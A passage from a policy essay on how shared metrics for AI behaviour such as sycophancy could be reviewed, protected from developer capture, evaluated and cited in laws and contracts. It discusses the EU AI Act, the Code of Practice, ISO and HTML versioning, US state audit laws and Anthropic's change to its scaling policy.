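The group's future is doubtful. The European Commission's timeline of the Council's ministerial meetings ends in April 2024, and no third edition of the glossary appears to have followed. A behavioural standard would need an institution able to outlast the governments that set it up.

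### Seventy-nine open comments

The review of Every Eval Ever, the shared format for recording test results, had no comparable finish. EvalEval's *Review summary*, a July 2026 snapshot of comments on version 0.2.2 of the format's schema (the formal description of its fields), lists 79 open comments and none resolved.

That count overstates the backlog because it includes every reply. Five of the eight comments on the schema as a whole belong to one exchange about file names, which ended in agreement. The reviewers commented in a Google Doc, but the maintainers also discussed the schema on Slack and made changes on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They had closed at least one issue there, about two benchmarks whose records received the same file name. They may also have settled other points after the snapshot.

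Some of the open questions were important, though. The field that identifies the metric has the most comments, with nine. Another problem was that, for a test in several languages, the schema treated each language's score and the average across all of them as the same kind of result, so software had no reliable way to distinguish them. One reviewer wanted a label for averages, while another preferred to nest the separate scores beneath them.

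The maintainers were also still deciding how to record the relationship between an evaluator and a model's developer, which is difficult when a website republishes scores from elsewhere. Under a proposed fix, the record would describe whoever ran the test and list the website only as the collector. The choice could affect statistics, like those in *Evaluation Cards*, on how many results come from developers alone.

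The EU-US group had six people responsible for the outcome and a ministerial meeting as a deadline. The EvalEval snapshot shows neither a deadline nor a named person to decide each question. The projects differ in too many other ways to prove that this caused their different results. Still, a review body could easily keep one public list of proposals, showing who is responsible for each, when a decision is due and the outcome. People would then know whether an open comment was still under discussion or had been forgotten.

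### Why developers have too much to gain

Regulatory capture occurs when organisations gain control over the rules they are subject to. A review body for AI behaviour would be especially exposed to this because it couldn't do its job without developers, who control access to their models and know how their products use memory, tools and standing instructions. Paskov and colleagues want developers to give the taskforce access to versions without safety measures, to other models in the same family and to information about training data. A developer unhappy with a new metric could delay or limit this access.

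Developers can also gain an advantage from contact with the people who make a test. Manheim and colleagues cite Epoch AI's FrontierMath as an example. OpenAI had access to its questions and many of the answers, which the public did not know at first. Such access could help a developer fit a model to the test even without training on the questions.

Manheim and colleagues cite research showing that audits in chocolate production and mining often did more to protect companies' reputations than to correct abuses. They also object to voluntary frameworks in which AI companies set the terms of their own oversight, which they compare to a business choosing its own accounting standards. These comparisons show that capture is a common problem, but they don't establish how likely it is in a body that sets behavioural metrics.

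Capture need not involve bad faith. Consider again the proposal to stop counting polite openings as sycophancy, and suppose that developer A made it. The review body regrades 1,000 stored responses from each of three developers' models:

| Developer | Sycophancy under the old rubric | Under the proposed rubric |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 6% |
| B | 10% | 9% |
| C | 11% | 10% |

Developer A would move from last place to first. Its model may simply be more polite than the others, in which case the old rubric was unfair to it. Or the new rubric may excuse real flattery at the start of a response. To find out, the review body could ask people to read the responses whose marks changed, without telling them which model wrote each one. B and C would lose their lead, so the review body should treat their objections with the same caution.

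The review body should publish a table like this before any vote on a rubric. This would take little work if developers had already submitted stored responses, and it would let everyone see who stood to gain.

### How well the safeguards work

Rules on conflicts of interest are the most obvious protection. The AI Act, for example, requires members of the Scientific Panel to be independent of industry. But Paskov and colleagues worry that a public body will struggle to find enough talent if it can't match industry salaries or hire researchers with industry ties. They suggest taking advice from industry experts who are not members. That seems a sensible compromise, because developers could explain how their products work without voting on how to grade them.

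The evidence that independence prevents capture is mixed. Manheim and colleagues point to independent bodies in accounting, aviation, nuclear energy and medicine. But they also cite research on the industry's influence over the US medicines regulator, and accept that a board alone would not solve the problem. Conflict-of-interest rules should also apply to people outside the AI companies, such as an auditor whose clients are developers or a researcher whose own benchmark is a candidate for the standard.

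Publishing reasons for decisions is practical, since the EU-US group published its criteria and the comments it received. The records that MLCommons plans to keep for each prompt should also help its choices withstand outside scrutiny. But a general list of criteria is not enough. If the review body rejected a proposal to count agreement with delusions as sycophancy, the proposers would need to know whether it found the definition unclear, the evidence weak or the judges unreliable, because each problem would call for a different response.

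Secrecy agreements can make published reasons incomplete. Manheim and colleagues argue that auditors may need to sign such agreements to get full access to a developer's staff, but that the agreements should be public. Readers would know what kinds of information an auditor wasn't allowed to share. The same rule would suit members of a review body who had seen confidential test results.

Members who disagree with a decision should be able to publish their reasons too. The EU-US experts aimed for definitions that everyone could accept, so readers can't tell which ones were contentious. Suppose a review body voted five to four to exempt polite openings. A published dissent would show readers that experts disagreed about this boundary, and some developers might report rates both with and without the exemption. Allowing dissents would also let the body act without waiting for everyone to agree.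 The proposals contain no evidence on whether published dissent reduces capture. Publishing dissents could also put pressure on members who depend on developers for future work.

Appeals can correct bad decisions, and the procedure for deprecating benchmarks described earlier includes them. However, the case for including them rests on a hypothetical example rather than a record of real appeals. Large developers could also use appeals to delay changes they dislike, because they can afford to prepare them. A review body could reduce this risk by keeping its decision in force during an appeal and accepting only appeals based on new evidence or a breach of procedure.

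The last safeguard is to stop people from approving their own proposals. In the EU-US group, the same experts assessed the comments, wrote the amendments and approved the final text. There is no sign that this harmed the glossary, but people have more reason to favour their own side when revising a behavioural metric. Strict separation may be hard in such a small field. For example, the BenchRisk ratings share authors with the benchmark that came top. Applying the rule to each change separately would be more realistic, so that someone who proposed a new sycophancy rubric could still vote on a dishonesty metric.

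No one has shown that any of these safeguards prevents capture in a body that sets AI metrics. Publishing how each proposal would affect every developer's score seems the most useful, because outsiders can check it. Conflict-of-interest rules and appeals depend more on whether the body applies them fairly.

### Finding out whether a revision helped

A review body can follow all these rules and still make a metric worse. Lane's report for NIST, the US standards agency, describes how to find out whether an AI standard achieves its aims, using methods adapted from those economists use to evaluate public programmes such as training schemes. The report does not necessarily reflect NIST's views, and nobody has yet applied the approach to standards.

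The evaluation starts with a theory of change, an account of how the standard is supposed to produce its benefits. The table applies Lane's five stages to a revised sycophancy metric.

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Experts' time, stored responses and public comments |
| Activities | Drafting the new rubric and testing judges on it |
| Outputs | Version 2 of the metric |
| Outcomes | Developers adopt it, and customers can compare their results |
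| Goals | Chatbots mislead fewer people through flattery |

Writing these stages down before the revision helps evaluators decide what to measure. It also discourages a review body from counting publication as success, since a new version has no value if developers ignore it. Lane suggests tracking adoption through downloads, citations, surveys and checks on whether published documents follow the standard. If developers don't adopt a revision, evaluators should find out why, for example whether it was too complicated or came too late.

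The harder task is to estimate what would have happened without the revision. Suppose an outside laboratory tries to reproduce developers' published sycophancy results. Before the revision, it succeeds with 40% of them. A year later, it succeeds with 70% of results from developers that adopted version 2 and 55% from those that stayed with version 1. The adopters improved by 30 points, but the others improved by 15 without the new version. The estimated effect of the revision is therefore:

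(70 − 40) − (55 − 40) = 15 points

Economists call this method difference in differences. It assumes that the adopters would otherwise have improved as much as the others did. That may be wrong, because developers that volunteer for a new standard may already be more careful. Lane warns about this problem and about having too few cases for a reliable answer. With perhaps a dozen large developers, a study of a behavioural standard could easily have both problems.

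A review body could use a simpler comparison to judge the quality of the metric itself. Lane notes that the alternative to a standard may be another standard, which here is the old version. Testers could run both versions on the same ten models and have people rate a sample of those models' real conversations, without knowing which model was which. The version whose scores better matched the ratings would be the better measure, at least for those conversations. This test would not need a comparison group of developers and could take place before the old version was retired, but it wouldn't show whether the new version led customers to make better choices.

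Evaluators should be independent of the review body and collect their first data before the revision takes effect. They may have to wait a long time to learn whether it meets its final goals. Lane reports that agricultural research most commonly took 11 to 20 years to produce a return on investment. AI standards may show results sooner, but a metric could go through many versions before anyone knew whether the first had reduced harm. Early outcomes, such as reproducible results, are therefore more useful for deciding what to revise next.

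A full evaluation can also be expensive. A US task force recommended spending $5 million a year to evaluate the operator of a planned national AI research resource. That was only about 1% of the operator's proposed budget, but a small standards body might not have $5 million in total. Lane recommends doing a feasibility study first and says evaluations that use existing data can be quite cheap. For most revisions, the comparison of old and new versions on ten models would probably be enough.

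### The cost of keeping up

Each revision also takes up developers' and evaluators' staff time. Suppose a new version takes ten working days to install, test and explain to customers, and the maintainers release four a year. An evaluation group of two people would spend 40 of its roughly 440 working days a year on updates, or 9%. For a company with 50 people, the same 40 days would be less than 0.4%. The computing may cost much less than the staff time, as Messing's $75 study of AI judges suggests.

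Paskov and colleagues warn that extra procedures could discourage new evaluators from entering the field and leave existing ones less time to try new methods. This would especially hurt a behavioural standard, because independent researchers found many of the faults described in earlier sections. Frequent revisions can also make capture easier. A large developer can assign someone to answer every consultation, but a two-person group may miss a two-week comment period, and the review body would then hear mostly from the companies it was supposed to oversee.

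Having no shared standard also burdens small developers, who may have to satisfy several sets of requirements. Lane notes that small and medium-sized companies especially benefit from designing for one standard instead of many. According to Manheim and colleagues, inconsistent national rules for medicines have done the most harm in poorer countries. The aim should therefore be to make revisions easier to adopt, without leaving faulty metrics in place to save people work.

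Much of the work needs doing only once. Maintainers could release each new version as software that runs with any model, as Paskov and colleagues recommend for evaluations in general. Maintainers could also regrade stored responses centrally and provide a tool that converts old records to the new format. The maintainers of Every Eval Ever were working on such a tool in July 2026, though it was still awaiting approval.

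The review body could release ordinary changes together once a year, with several months' notice, and issue immediate warnings only for serious faults. A warning that a prompt set had leaked would take a small evaluator almost no time to read, but a new rubric could take weeks to adopt.

Small developers could also have extra time to move to a new version. But a developer might then run both versions and publish the better result. To prevent this, the standard could require developers to register which version they will use before they test a model, and to label the result with that version.

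## How can laws and contracts rely on a standard that keeps changing?

If developers register the version they will use, everyone knows which test they ran. A law or contract must also settle which version will apply, possibly years after it is written. Its drafters can cite a dated version of the standard, such as "version 1.0, 1 March 2027", or use an open citation, which refers to the latest version, whatever it contains.

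A law or contract that cites a dated version of a standard lets people know their duties in advance, but it can keep a metric in force after the maintainers have deprecated it. Citing whichever version is current avoids this problem, but it allows the people who edit the standard to change a legal duty without asking a parliament or the parties to the contract.

US federal agencies must use dated citations when they make a private standard part of a regulation. Approval covers only one edition, so a later edition has no legal force until the agency amends its rule. In the EU, product safety laws set general requirements, and the European Commission lists dated standards that companies can follow to show that they meet those requirements. When a standards body revises a listed standard, the Commission can list the new edition without amending the law and set a date after which the old one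 can no longer be used for this purpose.

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, give a reason to be wary of open citation. They argue that policymakers treat AI evaluations as standards, although standards normally rest on consensus among subject experts. This shifts authority from regulators to the people who write the evaluations, many of whom work for companies that sell AI. Dated citation only partly answers this objection, because legislators can examine a fixed text before they adopt it but may not be able to tell whether its rubric measures flattery accurately.

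### A contract with a 5% limit

Suppose a bank buys a chatbot under a contract that allows sycophancy in at most 5% of responses, as measured by the standard. The chatbot scores exactly 5% on version 1. Version 2 then adds agreement with delusions to the definition of sycophancy, and the unchanged chatbot scores 10%.

| Version cited in the contract | Position after version 2 | Who bears the risk |
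|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | The chatbot still complies, at 5% | The bank, which has no remedy for a behaviour that version 1 ignores |
| The latest version | The chatbot is in breach, at 10% | The supplier, which has broken a promise without changing its product |

An open citation can also hurt the bank. If version 2 were more lenient and gave the chatbot 2%, the chatbot's score could more than double before the supplier broke the contract. A dated citation can become impossible to apply if, for example, version 1 specifies an AI judge that its developer has since withdrawn.

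The parties could reset the limit to 10%, which would be about as strict as before, because the linking formula in the earlier example converts 5% on the old metric into 10% on the new one. But the anchor models used for that formula scored between 10% and 30% on the old metric, so the parties would need anchors closer to 5%. The new limit would also suit the bank only if it accepts the current rate of agreement with delusions. If such responses make up half of the 10%, the bank may prefer to keep the 5% limit for the older kinds of sycophancy and negotiate a much lower one for delusions.

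A transition period would give the supplier time to adapt. For example, the supplier could report both scores for six months while only the version 1 limit applied. This wouldn't be enough by itself, because if neither the chatbot nor the limit changed, the supplier would be in breach as soon as the six months ended.

The contract could instead apply version 1 to chatbots delivered before the change and version 2 to later ones. EU law has two similar rules for AI already released. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), high-risk AI systems already in service when the new rules start will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. General-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 get only a temporary exemption, as the European Commission gives them until 2 August 2027 to comply.

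A lasting exemption works poorly for a chatbot unless the contract defines what counts as a significant change, because the supplier could replace the model piece by piece and keep the old limit. The exemption could end when the supplier retrains the model or rewrites its standing instructions, since Keough's results show how much instructions alone can alter sycophancy.

These remedies work best together. Using the version numbers suggested earlier, the contract could provide that:

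- Patch and minor versions apply automatically, because they don't change scores on existing metrics.
- A major version applies after six months, during which the supplier reports both scores.
- The parties reset the limit using anchor models, and a named independent expert decides if they can't agree.
- Chatbots already delivered stay on the old version until the supplier significantly changes them.
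- Either party can demand immediate talks if the maintainers deprecate the old version because of a serious fault.

The contract should also fix the sample size. If testers grade 400 responses, a chatbot whose true rate is exactly at the 5% limit will exceed it by chance in over 40% of tests. The parties could agree to treat a result as a breach only if it is clearly above the limit, or to retest with a larger sample.

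Some buyers avoid numerical limits. Chan describes a US executive order that requires language models bought by the federal government to be truthful when users ask for facts. Official guidance lists evidence that agencies can request, such as vendor actions that affect the accuracy of a model's answers. A new metric can't put a vendor in breach of such a term, but neither side knows in advance how many errors would breach it.

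### Who may change the rules, and how often

Several existing instruments could support a behavioural standard, and their review intervals differ widely.

| Instrument | Who may act | Review interval |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15(2) | The Commission encourages others to develop benchmarks | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects | "When necessary" |
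| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office leads the review, and each developer decides whether to sign the result | At least every two years |
| ISO/IEC standards | National standards bodies vote to confirm, revise or withdraw | At least every five years |
| NIST's draft on documentation | A US committee, then ISO/IEC | ISO/IEC's, if it adopts the text |
| NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations | NIST | At NIST's discretion |

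Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as some used in recruitment, to be accurate and robust. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, cite its second paragraph as the basis for benchmarks and measurement methods, but that paragraph only requires the European Commission to encourage their development. *Recital 74*, an explanatory part of the Act, suggests that the Commission work with bodies that specialise in measurement and benchmarking. Providers should also state the expected level of performance metrics in a system's instructions, and these could include a shared behaviour metric.

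Even this duty may not apply to every high-risk product. A July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, allows the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 for certain products if other EU laws protect people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones.

Article 51(3) gives the Commission more power. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The Commission must change this threshold and add to the benchmarks when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Developers therefore face a rule that can change, but a public authority makes the change and elected bodies can block it. The power covers only which models face the extra duties,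 so the Commission couldn't use it to impose a limit on sycophancy.

San Joaquin and colleagues propose using both articles to retire faulty benchmarks. The AI Office would publish lists of deprecated benchmarks, and developers with models on the EU market would have to update their model cards by a deadline. If a card didn't state a version, readers would assume that any test run before a version change used the old version. That default would also be useful in contracts.

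The legal basis for this plan looks weak. San Joaquin and colleagues describe Article 15(2) as a mandate to manage evaluations, but it creates only a duty to encourage benchmarks, which is a much lesser duty. Article 51(3) offers a firmer basis but concerns classification. The AI Office could probably publish such lists as advice, but compulsory updates to model cards might need a new law.

### A code that developers can decline to sign

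The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. It addresses model behaviour more directly than either article. As Chan notes, Measure 7.1 requires signatories to give the AI Office their model specs. They may also have to report on behaviours linked to systemic risk, such as deception and manipulation, but probably not on other behaviours.

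The AI Office can update the Code because of new technology, new risks or experience with the rules. An update doesn't bind existing signatories automatically. The European Commission (2025) explains that they will receive the new text and an invitation to sign it, and that they can withdraw at any time. The Code therefore works like a dated citation, and each developer must sign again to move to a new version. Nobody can change a company's commitments without its consent, but two companies could be following different versions.

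Developers who decline still have to meet the Act's requirements, which the Commission has been able to enforce with fines since 2 August 2026. They must show by other means that they comply, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information. This gives developers a reason to sign an update they dislike, but that reason would be much weaker for a behavioural standard with no law behind it.

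The Code's practical meaning can also change between reviews. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) reports on a July 2026 meeting between signatories and the AI Office. The Office explained that data on how people use a model can form part of the monitoring required after release and can feed into the assessment of systemic risk. It published its report on the meeting within three weeks. Such guidance is quick, but it can change what companies must do in practice without changing the text. Maintainers of a behavioural standard should therefore date their guidance and archive it with each version.

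### Slow standards and fast releases

ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, and a committee can start a revision earlier. ISO/IEC's transparency taxonomy dates from 2025, so its first regular review could be as late as 2030.

NIST wants to speed up the start of this process by writing "zero drafts", early texts that it hands to standards committees. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025) outlines one on documentation for datasets and models. NIST will submit the finished draft to INCITS/AI, the US committee that takes part in ISO/IEC's work on AI. If ISO/IEC adopts it, NIST expects to have no more influence over the text than any other contributor, and doesn't plan to maintain it. A law that cited the resulting standard would therefore depend on ISO/IEC for corrections, rather than NIST.

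A behavioural standard could copy the outline's structure. The outline's main standard would contain templates with broadly agreed fields, and a possible second part would explain how to fill them in. A law could cite the stable first part and leave test items, judges and instructions to a document that changes more often. The outline leaves out whole AI systems because NIST considers their documentation less well studied. That is a serious gap for a behavioural standard, because behaviour depends heavily on the tools, memory and instructions around a model.

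NIST's other relevant draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, came out for comment in January 2026 and offers voluntary guidance on running and reporting such tests. A contract could cite it for good practice, but would still have to specify the behaviour, the metric and the limit.

None of these intervals matches the pace of model releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, as 9to5Mac and Reuters reported. OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to AFP. The Code's two-year interval is about 35 times as long as the 21 days between Anthropic's releases, and ISO's five-year interval is about 87 times as long.

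Formal reviews therefore suit the parts of a standard that should stay stable, such as definitions, reporting duties and the rules for choosing a version. Urgent repairs need the faster procedures described earlier.

The EU faced a similar choice over when its rules for high-risk AI systems should begin. The Commission proposed linking the start to the readiness of standards and other support, but the final law set fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components in certain products. Companies can plan around those dates, but the duties will begin even if the standards are late. A law that cites a behavioural standard could reduce this risk by naming a fallback, such as the previous version.

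### HTML's live text and dated snapshots

For years, HTML, the language that tells browsers how to display a page, has had a "Living Standard" that its editors can change at any time. A group called WHATWG maintains it, keeping a snapshot of the text after every change and publishing a dated Review Draft about every six months.

The Review Drafts exist largely for legal reasons. Companies that contribute to HTML promise not to use certain patents against people who implement it, and their lawyers need a fixed text to check first. Browser engineers work from the live text, because an old snapshot may contain errors that the editors have already corrected.

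HTML also shows the danger of letting two organisations maintain rival texts. For several years the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published numbered editions of HTML while WHATWG edited the live one, and the texts diverged. In 2019 they agreed that WHATWG would maintain a single text and that W3C could endorse its Review Drafts. A regulator that wants a stable edition of a behavioural standard should likewise adopt a snapshot from the maintainers instead of producing its own variant.

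Pairing a live text with snapshots would also work well for behaviour metrics. Testers could try new items and rubrics in the live version, while laws and contracts cited a snapshot. But a snapshot of the HTML standard is only a document, which takes almost no effort to keep. Maintainers of a behaviour metric would also have to keep the test items, harness and judge for each snapshot, as they would for a frozen metric.

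HTML's success with open citation carries over less well to AI behaviour standards. HTML's editors try hard not to break existing websites, so a page from 2010 usually still works under the 2026 text, but a new sycophancy rubric can double the score of an unchanged model. HTML's editors also learn of mistakes quickly, because a bad change can make pages visibly fail in browsers. If a new rubric fails to penalise real flattery, nothing visibly breaks, and developers' scores improve.

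Both fields also face the problem of who controls the standard. The browser makers Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla run WHATWG's steering group, and a significant change normally needs support from at least two browser makers. This helps ensure that browsers will implement what the editors write. A behavioural standard run in the same way would let AI developers control how their own models are graded.

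### Audits against a developer's own rules

An audit law has to give auditors a standard to check against. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent annual audits of the largest AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

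Developers write much of what the auditors will check. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a summary of the bill that became the law, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and update it every year. They must also publish a transparency report before they release a new or substantially modified model. Akerman says the purpose of the audits is to determine whether developers follow their own stated protocols.

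This arrangement avoids writing into law a metric that may soon stop working. It also means two developers can pass while measuring quite different things. A developer that promises little may find the audit easier than one that promises a lot.

A behavioural standard could fill part of this gap if developers named a dated version of it in their frameworks. The auditor would then check whether they had run that version and reported the results as it requires. The yearly update would be a natural time to adopt a new version. If a developer changed versions during an audit year, the auditor would need to apply each version to the period when it was in force. But the frameworks concern catastrophic risks, so the law gives developers more reason to include deception than everyday flattery.

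California chose a voluntary system under Senate Bill 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 9 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The law sets up "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems, according to a California State Senate press release. They must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. Working groups will gather views on which safety standards to use. A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with its own rules on independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

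An earlier draft of Senate Bill 813, analysed by the California State Assembly, would have created a commission to publish criteria for auditors, with minimum standards based on what California law requires and advanced standards based on emerging best practice. The commission could have updated a shared test without a new law, but it would also have gained considerable power over companies' duties. Under the voluntary system, compliance depends largely on what people accept as a "credible" method, so two organisations could use different sycophancy tests and both reasonably claim to meet the requirement.

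### Commitments that their author can rewrite

An audit against a developer's own framework gives limited protection if the developer can weaken the framework first. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Illinois used as a model, addresses this by requiring disclosure, though it doesn't let outsiders prevent a change. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

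Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, shows how much such a change can matter. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer could leave less careful developers in the lead and make the world less safe. The publication Transformer took a bleaker view, headlining its article "The end of voluntary pauses".

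Anthropic's argument has some force, because a pause does less good if competitors carry on. Companies should also be able to correct a policy that rests on a mistaken forecast, just as maintainers correct a faulty metric. But the company that the pledge would have constrained also decided to remove it. An outsider can't easily tell whether such a company has learnt something new or found its promise inconvenient.

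If a contract had required Anthropic to follow its "current" policy, the pause pledge would have dropped out of the contract on 24 February. A contract that cited the previous version by date would have kept the pledge, at least on paper.

A behavioural standard can limit this problem by letting developers choose whether to adopt it but not what it requires. A developer that no longer wanted to report its sycophancy rate could withdraw, as signatories of the EU's Code can. It should have to withdraw publicly, give notice, and complete any reports already due under the version it had adopted. It could still write a weaker policy of its own but couldn't present it as compliance with the standard.
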